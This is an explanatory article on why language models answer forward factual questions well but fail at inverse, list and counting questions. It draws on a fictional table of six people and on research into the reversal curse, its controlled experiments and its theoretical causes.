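# Why language models fail at inverse, list and counting questions over facts they know

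## Four kinds of question about the same facts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train these models on enormous collections of writing, from which the models learn many facts, such as capitals, birth dates, authors and who held which office. Many people now ask a model factual questions that they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia.

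Whether a model answers correctly depends partly on the direction of the question. In 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from this example. The "reversal curse" is the finding that a model trained only on "A is B" does not learn to answer "B is A". Lists and counts go wrong in a different way. A model that gives the right employer when asked about each person at a company may still leave out half the staff when asked who works there.

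These failures are easiest to tell apart in a set of facts small enough to check by eye. The six people and two companies below are fictional.

| Person | Birthplace | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lindqvist | Bergen | Halden Optics |
| Bruno Salles | Lyon | Halden Optics |
| Chiara Motta | Turin | Corvan Bank |
| Dario Petrov | Lyon | Halden Optics |
| Elif Demir | Izmir | Corvan Bank |
| Farid Nazari | Turin | Halden Optics |

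### One table, four queries

In mathematics, a relation between two kinds of thing is a set of pairs. Here, "was born in" is the set B of six pairs, including (Ada, Bergen) and (Bruno, Lyon), and "works at" is another set of six pairs, W. Modern databases are based on this idea, which E. F. Codd proposed in 1970 in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*. When the pairs are written as rows of a table, the order of the rows doesn't matter. Swapping the two columns gives what Codd called the converse relation, which is the same pairs read from right to left.

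Suppose a model has only read about these people in sentences that name the person first, such as "Ada Lindqvist was born in Bergen" or "Ada Lindqvist works at Halden Optics". A forward query gives the entity that the training text names first and asks for what follows. An inverse query gives the later entity and asks for the first. A set-valued query asks for every item that meets a condition, and an aggregate query asks for something computed over a whole set, such as a count, a sum or a maximum.

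| Form | Question | In symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Where was Ada born? | the b with (Ada, b) ∈ B | Bergen |
| Inverse | Who was born in Bergen? | the a with (a, Bergen) ∈ B | Ada |
| Set-valued | Who works at Halden Optics? | {a : (a, Halden Optics) ∈ W} | Ada, Bruno, Dario, Farid |
| Aggregate | How many people work at Halden Optics? | the size of that set | 4 |

Anyone with the table can answer all four questions in a few seconds. The last three can be answered the same way, by running a finger down a column and stopping at every match. Checking every candidate one by one against a condition is called a scan.

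### Direction and cardinality

The four names overlap. "Who works at Halden Optics?" is set-valued, but it is also inverse, because the text put the people before the company. Two separate difficulties are at work. Direction concerns whether the training text named the given entity first. Cardinality is the number of correct answers. Either can vary while the other stays fixed:

| | One answer | Several answers |
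|---|---|---|
| Forward | Where was Ada born? | Which cities are in France? |
| Inverse | Who was born in Bergen? | Who was born in Lyon? |

The question about French cities belongs in the top row only if the model learned them from something like an article on France that lists its cities. If it learned them from thousands of separate articles, each opening "X is a city in France", the same question is inverse. Direction therefore depends on both the question and the training text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines it by which entity appears first in the source. For example, if the source names Oasis before the Boardwalk club, where the band played its first gig, then "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" is the inverse question. This complicates any test on a released model, because outsiders seldom see the training data and the web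 tends to state famous facts in both orders. A correct answer to an inverse question about a celebrity may mean only that the training data also stated the fact in the opposite order.

Questions about dates can mix the two difficulties. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic biographies with sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", followed by her university, employer and so on. "Who was born on October 2, 1996?" is an inverse question about that text. It has one answer if Anya is the only person in the biographies born that day, several if others share her birth date, and a very large number in the real world.

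Inverse questions about ordinary facts often have several correct answers. Each person has one birthplace, but a town may have thousands of natives, so asking who was born there is both an inverse question and a list question. A wrong answer could come from either difficulty. Lv and colleagues separated the two by constructing a relation that is one-to-one in both directions, with each fictional name paired with exactly one description. Any remaining gap in performance between the two directions cannot come from the number of answers.

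The number of answers can also be zero. *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system for a shared task in which a model must return, from memory, the complete set of answers for a given subject and relation. In that task's data, New Zealand has no land borders, while the Nobel Prize in Physics has 229 recipients. A model asked for a name tends to supply one even when there is no correct answer. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) prompted GPT-3, one of the largest models of its day, with "the first woman on the moon was". It continued with Sally Ride and other astronauts, none of whom landed there. Bui and colleagues, using a 24-billion-parameter model from 2025, still had to add an explicit step in which the model decides whether any answer exists.

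### Scoring a list

A single answer is right or wrong, but a list can be partly right, and it can fail by including wrong names or by omitting correct ones. Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct. Completeness is the share of all correct answers that the system returned. (Papers usually call the second measure "recall", a word that here always means the act of producing a fact from memory.) F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

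F1 = 2 × precision × completeness / (precision + completeness)

Four possible replies to "Who works at Halden Optics?", where the correct set is Ada, Bruno, Dario and Farid, come out as follows.

| Reply | Precision | Completeness | F1 | Names in reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Ada, Bruno, Elif | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 3 |
| Ada, Bruno, Farid, Elif | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 |
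| All six people | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 6 |

The harmonic mean punishes imbalance. The first reply contains no error, and an ordinary average would give it 0.63, yet it misses three of the four employees and F1 puts it at 0.40. The third reply is more interesting, because it leaves out Dario, wrongly includes Elif, and still has four names. Someone who asked only "How many?" would have received the correct number from an incorrect list. The last reply has the best F1 of all, yet its count is too high by two. An aggregate therefore needs its own score, normally an exact match or a tolerance. (The evaluator that Bui and colleagues used accepts land areas and stadium capacities within 5%.)

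When the correct set is empty, completeness is zero divided by zero, so scorers have to set a rule, usually full marks for an empty reply and none for anything else. The averaging method also affects the score. Bui and colleagues average the F1 scores of individual records, so a list of all the winners of a prize counts as much as one person's place of death. Their system scored 0.62 overall, with 0.95 on land borders and 0.37 on award winners. But only 10 of the 475 test records were about awards, so the overall score would have dropped by less than 0.01 if all those lists had scored zero. A respectable average over mixed questions is therefore weak evidence of performance on long lists.

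### How a model turns a question into an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. In the book's example, the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. To generate text, the system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position. Each token therefore depends only on the tokens before it.

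The model computes these probabilities in a very large calculation whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, whose parameters Meta published, has 405 billion of them. During pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text in turn, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens this way. The model has no separate store of facts, so whatever it retains about Bergen or Ada Lindqvist is spread across the same parameters that produce its grammar.

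Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on an additional, usually much smaller, dataset. Developers use one form of it to make a model follow instructions and answer questions, and researchers use it to teach a model new facts under controlled conditions. Both uses change the model's parameters. A prompt changes only the context window, which is the text the model can look back on while it generates. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares this window to a working memory, as distinct from the corpus the model was trained on. If a user pastes the table of six people into the prompt, the model can read the names and companies directly from it, but it does not keep the table after the conversation ends.

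In closed-book answering, the model gets the question without documents or tools and must answer from its parameters. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) uses this setting on the grounds that any correct answer must then reflect stored knowledge. This is nearly true, though a model can sometimes guess correctly.

A language model answers a closed-book question by continuing the text. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it produces "Charles" because that token is likely after such a question, and then "Darwin" because that is likely after "Charles", without consulting a list of authors.

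### Why a database works in both directions

A database holding the table of six people can easily answer "Who was born in Bergen?". Without an index, it scans the birthplace column row by row. If the question comes up often, an administrator can add an index on that column, which PostgreSQL's *Introduction* to indexes compares to the alphabetical index at the back of a book. The database then goes a few levels down a search tree and finds the matching rows without reading the rest. An index on the person column does the same for forward questions.

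The index speeds up queries but adds no information, as Codd noted in 1970 when he called an index redundant from an informational standpoint. Without it, a query takes longer but returns the same answer. Codd also wrote that users should expect to treat any column as the known and any other as the unknown, because the information "(like Everest) is there". He called this "symmetric exploitation". It takes two directed paths for a relation with two columns, one each way, and n factorial paths for a relation with n columns. Codd did not expect the paths to be equally fast.

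Next-token training doesn't provide the second path. Lv and colleagues point out that when names always come before birthplaces, training raises the probability of the birthplace given the name, written p(b|a), but doesn't ensure that p(a|b), the probability of the name given the birthplace, rises too. A database without an index can still scan its rows, but a model has no rows to scan, and Razniewski and colleagues observe that nobody can enumerate the knowledge stored in one. When they prompted GPT-3 with "the Turing Award was won by", it gave two real winners and one false one. Lower-ranked continuations would have included more of the 73 winners at the time, but also more false names, with no sign of where to stop.

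Allen-Zhu and Li concluded from their training experiments that language models cannot serve as databases. Later tests on released models found that inverse recall was weaker than forward recall but not absent. To interpret such results, we have to decide what it means for a model to know a fact.

### What it takes to say that a model knows a fact

Anyone with access to a database can check whether it contains a row. Checking whether a language model knows a fact means relying on its behavior or on the network's internal activity, which outsiders cannot see in commercial systems and researchers cannot yet read reliably. "The model knows that Ada was born in Bergen" therefore has no settled meaning until someone specifies how to test it.

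For some years the usual test was a single sentence with a gap. A model counted as knowing the capital of Germany if it completed "The capital of Germany is" correctly. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that models give inconsistent answers to sentences that mean the same thing, so the result can depend on the wording. The paper also asks which related facts a model must know, for example whether it can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami.

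Changing the test can also raise the score. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) restricted each model's output, token by token, to a curated set of real entities. This made open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters substantially more accurate than they were with ordinary generation, without changing their parameters. Some of the gain may come from easier guessing rather than memory, since the restriction rules out invalid answers.

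Calderon and colleagues split the question in two. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked each model every question eight times. A question's grade is the share of correct replies among those that a grader could mark right or wrong:

g = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably appeared in training. The researchers give the model the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and ask it either to continue the passage or to answer a direct question about the missing item. A grade above 0.5 on either task is enough. To count as known, the fact must earn a grade above 0.5 on all four of a separate set of questions, which are asked without the passage. These are a forward question and an inverse question, each phrased two ways.

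Suppose we apply the test to Ada. Given the start of her biography up to "was born in", the model writes "Bergen" in all eight tries. It also answers both forward questions correctly every time. Asked "Who was born in Bergen?", it gives her name in one of eight tries, a grade of 0.125. The fact is encoded and the model can recall it in the forward direction, but it does not count as known under this definition.

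Calderon and colleagues ran the four questions both with and without thinking, the text a model generates for itself before its final answer. They measured encoding only without it, since a model that reasons might work out a fact it had never stored. This yields five possible profiles for a fact:

- The model has neither encoded it nor can answer the questions.
- The model has encoded it but cannot answer them all, even with thinking.
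- The model has encoded it and answers directly.
- The model has encoded it and answers only with thinking.
- The model has not encoded it but answers with thinking, presumably by inference or a good guess.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest of the 13 models in the study, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed the stricter test on roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and on 11 to 12% with thinking. An ordinary accuracy score would not have separated these failures from facts the models had never stored, and more training text would help only with the missing facts.

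The encoding rate for more obscure material could be much lower than these figures, because developers are especially likely to train on Wikipedia. Every question in the set also has exactly one correct answer, so the results are evidence about direction but not about cardinality. A model could encode all six pairs in "works at", recall each one when given the person's name, and still be unable to list the staff of Halden Optics.

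## Experiments that control what the model was taught

Outsiders cannot find out how often a company's training text named Mary Lee Pfeiffer before Tom Cruise. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of direction therefore invent people who appear nowhere on the web, write every sentence about them, and train a model on those sentences. They then know which facts the model was trained on and in which direction each was stated.

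### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 make up celebrities, each with a description meant to be unique. For 30 of them, the training text always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, it put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

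The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on the resulting 3,600 short documents. They then asked about the celebrities described in only one order, using wordings that had not appeared in training. The largest model gave these shares of exactly correct answers:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
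|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is low partly because reproducing a description word for word is harder than reproducing a name. No similar difficulty explains the reversed scores. Guessing at random from the list of 30 names would have scored about 3%.

A model that scores zero may still have learned something, since training might make the right name more likely without making it the most likely. The researchers therefore prompted each model with a description and compared the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, or roughly 3 in 100,000 for each. Across 12 runs, three at each model size, no difference was statistically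 significant, and in 11 of them the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. Training on thirty sentences linking Daphne Barrington to her film did not measurably help the models name its director.

Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to remove the effect. They varied the learning rate and batch size, and repeated the test on Llama-7b, an open model from Meta. For the smallest GPT-3 model, they increased the training set to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases per fact. That model scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% on all reversed facts. Prompt tuning, which trains only a short string of input vectors placed before the text and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, didn't help either.

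The failure also occurs with sentences that don't describe who somebody is. The same researchers taught Llama models of 7 to 30 billion parameters how to respond to 1,100 questions. Some models read instructions with the question first, along the lines of "Answer 'What was your favorite book as a child?' with 'Charlotte's Web'." Others read the same instructions with the answer first, along the lines of "Answer with 'Charlotte's Web' when you see 'What was your favorite book as a child?'" The training text also included 1,000 of the pairs as ordinary questions and answers, and the researchers tested the models on the other 100. Models that had read the question first answered more than 80% of those correctly. Models that had read the answer first scored below 7%, and the researchers attributed even that to chance, because an answer learned for one question sometimes suits a related one.

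### The same fact in the prompt

The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of four sizes three worked examples and a statement such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'", then asked for it the other way round. The models scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one of them. The smallest model has 350 million parameters, yet a model 500 times its size could not reverse such statements from memory.

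Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, later gave models the same information either in the context window or through fine-tuning. Models generally drew more flexible conclusions from the context window. Fine-tuned models could answer reversed questions, however, when the facts were part of a larger structure of knowledge, which qualifies the earlier result. Berglund's celebrities had no such structure, since each appeared in the training text only as a single fact repeated in different words.

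### A hundred thousand biographies

A model might reverse facts more easily if they are in its original training data than if it is fine-tuned on a few dozen of them later. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training small networks from scratch only on synthetic biographies. The basic collection covered 100,000 people, each with six attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city). The researchers drew the sentence for each attribute from about 50 templates, and every biography began with the person's name.

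They then wrote ten kinds of inverse question, using five sets of clues that ranged from the birth date alone to all six attributes. For each set, one version asked for the first name and another for the full name. To teach the models the task, they used example questions with answers about half of the people. They tested the models on the other half, whose biographies were also in the training data.

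Accuracy was near zero on all ten tasks, including the easiest, which gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Ambiguity cannot explain this result. A birth date alone often fits more than one person, since there were 67,200 possible dates for 100,000 people, but a birth date and one of the 200 birth cities together identify a single person more than 99% of the time.

More varied text helped the models recall a person's attributes from the name, but not the name from the attributes. In companion experiments, the same researchers had found that forward recall averaged 9.7% with a single biography per person and rose above 96% with five differently worded versions whose sentences were shuffled. Inverse accuracy also did not improve when the researchers mixed the example questions into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, tried network designs modeled on GPT-2,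 Llama and Mistral, or went up to 5 million people and networks about five and a half times as large.

Accuracy on the inverse questions improved when the name came later in the training text. In some collections the name first appeared in the second or third sentence, or at the very end, so that a biography might include "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and finish with "The person's name is Anya Briar Forger." This control is the most useful part of the design because it shows that the questions were answerable and the networks were large enough. It also means that these models were no longer answering inverse queries, since the clues now came before the name in the training text.

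Order mattered even within an answer. When the training text always named the employer before the employer's city, a model could give Anya's employer and then its city, but did far worse if it had to give the city first. A model could also give a full birth date correctly but fail when asked for the year alone, because the month and day came before the year in the text.

### Facts that a model must work on before answering

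Allen-Zhu and Li found other weaknesses besides query direction. They asked questions that, like forward queries, start from the name but need a small step beyond recall, such as whether Anya was born in an even month. For other questions, they gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary luckiness rank from 0 to 99 and asked which of two people had the luckier major. The models could already recall the underlying attributes almost perfectly.

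Each model in the table below trained on examples about 50,000 people and then answered questions about other people. One column gives its accuracy when it had to answer immediately, and the last gives its accuracy when it wrote the attribute ("October") before the answer.

| Question | Guessing | Answer at once | Attribute written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
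| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Does one person have a luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much do the majors differ in luckiness? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The model learned to sort the 12 months into odd and even without first writing the month down, but very slowly, reaching 76% accuracy after 10,000 examples. With 100 majors, answering directly in this way barely worked. In the larger runs, 2.5 million examples brought accuracy to about 70% on comparing which of two majors was luckier, but only 1.2% on subtracting one major's luckiness from the other's. Training on a mixture of direct answers and answers that wrote the attribute down first did not teach the models to do without the written step. When these models had to answer directly, they scored 55.0% on the comparison and 1.2% on the subtraction.

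Any aggregate query over remembered facts contains steps like these. To find the oldest of ten people from memory, a model has to recall ten birth dates and compare them. These models could barely do that for two people without writing the dates down.

Writing things out helps here because the model can recall the attribute from the name, then do the rest of the work using text in the context window. In an inverse query, the model has the attribute and needs the name, so it can't start with forward recall. The exception is a fact with some kind of address. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number.

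### Choosing a name the model cannot produce

All the reversed questions so far asked a model to produce the answer unaided. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models on Berglund's celebrities, leaving out the group described in both orders, and asked about each fact in two formats. One was an open question. The other was multiple choice with four options, where guessing scores 25%. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model:

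| Order in the training text | Question gives | Model must supply | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | name | description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| Name first | description | name | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| Description first | name | description | 4.9 | 28.1 |
| Description first | description | name | 86.1 | 31.4 |

(The open scores measure how many of the correct answer's words turn up in the reply, so a wrong reply can earn a few points.)

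The open column reproduces the reversal curse. In the multiple-choice column, models that had read the names first could pick the right name for a description, an inverse question they almost never answered correctly in the open format. In the last row, where the model had read the descriptions first, it gave the right name 86% of the time in the open format but did little better than chance when the same name was one of four options. The other five models and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed the same pattern.

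To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer. The models usually began that fact with a name, even when the question began with a description. One model was trained on the statement that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece, and picked him. Unmodified chat models answering questions about real celebrities also began with a name more than 90% of the time, so the tendency was not a side effect of the fine-tuning.

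That habit accounts for every result in the table. If the training text put names first, a model that starts from each name it is given and recalls the matching description is answering forward queries. In multiple choice, it can do this for each of the four candidates. If the text put descriptions first, each of those steps is an inverse query, and recall fails. Lin and colleagues take the successes as evidence that models understand that "A is B" and "B is A" are equivalent, but forward recall from the options would produce the same scores without that understanding. They do have good evidence against the simpler explanation that models merely pick words that occurred together in training, because the words occurred together just as often in the description-first text, and the models failed there.

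The preference for names was hard to remove. Training for 20 passes over the data instead of 3 left accuracy at chance. Adding practice multiple-choice questions about other invented celebrities improved scores only for those celebrities. The researchers suggest that the preference may come from how human writing arranges information, but they do not settle on a cause.

### Fathers and sons

There is another way to read the reversal curse. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" and "Tom Cruise's mother" use different relation words, so a model might fail simply because it has not learned that one is the inverse of the other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, designed an experiment to separate this possibility from an effect of word order. They trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on short paragraphs about groups of three invented people,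 covering their jobs and how they were related. For most groups the text stated a relation from both sides, so the model could learn what "father" implies about "son". For 500 test groups it stated the relation from one side only. After reading "A is the father of B", a model could then face four questions:

| Question | Answer | Names in the trained order? | Needs the father–son rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
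| A is the father of whom? | B | yes | no |
| Who is the son of A? | B | yes | yes |
| Who is the father of B? | A | no | no |
| B is the son of whom? | A | no | yes |

The difficulty of the questions depended on the order of the names. If the models had failed because they didn't know the rule, the second and fourth questions would have been the hard ones. Under the best training conditions, the models answered "Who is the son of A?" correctly more than 95% of the time, although no sentence about those two people had contained the word "son". Accuracy on "Who is the father of B?", which repeats the relation in the training sentence, peaked at around 50%. The same gap appeared with symmetric relations such as "A is the friend of B". A model is unlikely to misunderstand what friendship implies, but it still did much worse when the question started from B.

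With more training groups, the models became able to apply the rule to new people introduced in the prompt. They went abruptly from almost never doing so to almost always doing so once the number of groups passed a few thousand. Meanwhile, their memory for the test groups got worse as more facts had to fit in the same 12 layers. At 200,000 groups, they correctly answered fewer than 5% of the questions that combined the rule with a remembered fact.

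For jobs, the training text used both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef"), and the gap between forward and inverse questions closed, as it had for Allen-Zhu and Li. It also closed in a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Zhu and colleagues warn that their diffusion training was immature and supports only the qualitative finding. Most of their results come from single runs with four sentence templates and a few relations.

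### Where the studies disagree

In all of these studies, models answered open inverse questions poorly even when they did well at forward recall, whether the researchers adapted a large model or trained a small one. The studies differ on how complete the failure is.

Allen-Zhu and Li hold that generative models cannot do inverse search unless the training text already states the fact in reverse. Yet models trained by Zhu and colleagues answered up to about half of the reversed questions correctly, most likely because their training paragraphs were arranged differently. In Allen-Zhu and Li's study, each biography described one person and opened with the name, so nothing about Anya came before "Anya". Zhu and colleagues' paragraphs each described three people, with the sentences shuffled. B's job could appear before the sentence "A is the father of B", so the model had to predict A after seeing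 B. This gave the model some training in the reverse direction without any reversed sentence. The exception that Lampinen and Chaudhry found for facts embedded in a larger structure may have a similar cause, but this is a guess.

Berglund and colleagues present the failure on reversed facts as a basic failure of logical deduction during training. They call this description a simplification, because a language model is trained to predict what people write and might have learned a conclusion that does not appear in its output. Their more careful claim is that sentences and their reversals tend to appear in the same collections of text, so a good learner trained on one should assign a higher probability to the other, and GPT-3 did not. Zhu's results count against the claim about deduction, since those models had learned the relevant logic and could apply it to remembered facts in the trained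 order. Together with the multiple-choice scores, these results suggest that the model stores the fact but can retrieve it in only one direction.

### Does it happen in ordinary pretraining?

Fine-tuning on invented celebrities and training a small network on biographies both differ from how a commercial model learns. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead examined models of up to 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had already pretrained on ordinary text. They used influence functions to estimate which training passages had most affected a given output. An influence function approximates how much more or less likely a particular completion would become if one more passage were added to the training set, without retraining the model.

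For the completion "George Washington" after "The first President of the United States was", the most influential passages all contained both the office and the name, with the office consistently first. To test this pattern, the researchers wrote passages about a fictional country, using the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Passages that put the office before the name had high estimated influence in many different wordings. Putting the name first cut the influence sharply, and deleting the office from the reversed sentence made no further difference. The reversed sentence's remaining influence therefore came only from the presence of the name, not from its link to the office. The researchers found the same result with an invented substance called gleem.

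Translation showed the effect too. For an English sentence followed by its Mandarin translation, the most influential passages were mainly English text followed by Mandarin. Grosse and colleagues report that reversing the order of the languages reduced influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but the lower figure is close to the 0.020 they measured for the Mandarin text alone.

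These are estimates. Grosse and colleagues point out that an influence function describes small changes around a model that has finished training, so it could miss ways in which a model reorganizes itself over a long training run. They also considered only some of the parameters and searched a fraction of the training text. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings, partly because of approximation errors. That is a good reason to distrust any single influence score, but it matters less when comparing two orders of the same sentence, because many of the errors should affect both orders alike. Influence scores alone would still be weak evidence for a directional effect in ordinary pretraining. The case is stronger because Allen-Zhu and Li found the same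 asymmetry by training models from scratch, without this approximation.

### What invented people leave open

Invented facts have the great advantage of making wrong answers interpretable. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the difficulty with real facts by asking whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. If a model trained on the web answers correctly, it may have worked out the answer or read an equivalent sentence. If it answers wrongly, it may not know the year, may not know what "odd" means, or may know both and fail to combine them. With synthetic biographies, the researchers can check that the model recalls the year, teach it what the question means, and make sure that its training data contains no equivalent sentence. A failure is evidence about how the model uses what it has stored only when these conditions are met.

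Scores from these experiments do not transfer to released models. The web states many famous facts in both orders and surrounds them with related ones, and the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that even a neighboring sentence can let a model recall a fact in reverse. Zero is the right expectation only for a fact that the training text states in a single direction and in isolation. Released models can score higher, as GPT-4 did when it named the celebrity child of a given parent in about a third of the cases that Berglund and colleagues tried. As Berglund and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments also cannot prove that no training method would avoid the problem.

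How much this affects web-trained models therefore depends on how many facts the web states in only one order, which these studies did not measure. Berglund and colleagues expect many such facts about obscure people and things, because many entities are mentioned only a few times. Other researchers have already located every mention of many entities in the training text of two open models, GPT-J and Bloom, and Berglund and colleagues suggest that these records could help to find facts the text never states in reverse.

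## Theory: why training stores facts in one direction

In the experiments with invented people, thirty paraphrases of a fact in one order did nothing to help a model recall it in the other. Part of the reason lies in what training measures. For each token in a text, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and training adjusts the parameters to shrink the total. If "was born in" counts as a single token, the penalty for "Ada was born in Bergen" is

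−log p(Ada) − log p(was born in | Ada) − log p(Bergen | Ada was born in)

The last term rewards the model for producing Bergen after Ada. No term rewards it for producing Ada after Bergen.

### One probability, two calculations

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the fact that the probability of a pair can be split in two ways:

p(Ada, Bergen) = p(Ada) × p(Bergen | Ada) = p(Bergen) × p(Ada | Bergen)

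The two products are always equal for true probabilities. The probability of a five-token sentence can be split into a product in 120 ways, one for each order of the tokens, and left-to-right training uses only one of them. In the paper's definition, a model suffers from the factorization curse if its own probabilities give a different product for some other order than for the training order. Such a model can predict tokens perfectly in the training order but poorly in other orders.

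The equality doesn't help because a network does not compute the second product from the first. Given "Bergen is the birthplace of", it runs its usual calculation with Bergen as the input, and nothing forces the result to agree with what it learned about Ada. Training on Ada's sentence can affect that result only through parameters that the two calculations share. Sharing does help with paraphrases, since models answer forward questions in wordings they never saw in training. But those questions still supply the name, which an inverse question leaves out.

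Kitouni and colleagues found the expected gap in a small test with unique key-value pairs. A left-to-right network gave the value for a key 100% of the time and the key for a value 0% of the time. Their argument applies to networks of any size and sentences of any length, but it shows only that training in one order doesn't guarantee success in the other. Showing that the shared parameters fail to transfer the fact requires analyzing a particular network.

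### A network small enough to solve exactly

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind most large language models. The model reads an entity and a relation and scores every possible next token, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Apart from a constant factor, each score is the sum of two entries in a table of weights, one for the entity and one for the relation.

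Many different tables would fit the same training sentences, so the proof relies on an earlier result about which one gradient descent, the standard training procedure, approaches. Among the tables that put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one by a fixed margin, training moves toward the one with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which is low for tables with a simple structure. By Theorem 3.3, if the training text contains only forward sentences about two or more pairs, and this smallest table is unique, then on an inverse question the correct person's margin over every other person is exactly zero.

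Take two pairs from the fictional table, Ada with Bergen and Elif with Izmir. The proof gives a formula for the smallest table, and with two pairs the formula yields these weights:

| Score for | Input: Ada | Input: Elif | Input: Bergen | Input: Izmir | Input: "was born in" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Elif | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Bergen | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
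| Izmir | −0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

For "Ada was born in", the network adds the Ada column to the "was born in" column. For "Bergen is the birthplace of", it subtracts the "was born in" column from the Bergen column, because the model represents the inverse relation as the exact negative of the forward one.

| Score for | "Ada was born in" | "Bergen is the birthplace of" |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.25 | 0.17 |
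| Elif | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Bergen | 0.75 | −0.17 |
| Izmir | −0.25 | −0.17 |

The forward answer is clear. On the inverse question, both people score above both cities, so the network has learned that the answer is a person. But it can't choose between Ada and Elif, because the four entries that would have to hold the inverse facts, in the upper part of the Bergen and Izmir columns, are all zero. Nothing in the training text requires those entries to differ from one another, and the smallest table leaves them at zero.

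The table still contains the information, because the largest weight in the Bergen row is under Ada. A person can find it by reading along the row, but the network's calculation always selects the column of the token it was given.

Ma and colleagues trained a one-layer network on ten pairs, and its weights matched the predicted pattern. But the proof depends on strong simplifications. Each name is a single token whose vector has nothing in common with any other name's. A transformer normally learns how much attention to give each earlier token, but here the entity and the relation always count equally. Each person is paired with exactly one city, and the training data contains no other facts about anyone. The result also depends on the training text, because adding sentences that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", fills the block of zeros. Ma and colleagues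 propose this as a remedy.

### Two other proofs

A simpler version of the argument appears in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about models that fill in hidden words. Suppose a text consists of two tokens, A and then B, and all weights start at zero. The prediction of B uses only the column of weights for A, so the penalty for that prediction doesn't depend on the column for B, and training never changes it. The probability of B after A rises toward 1, while the probability of A after B stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary.

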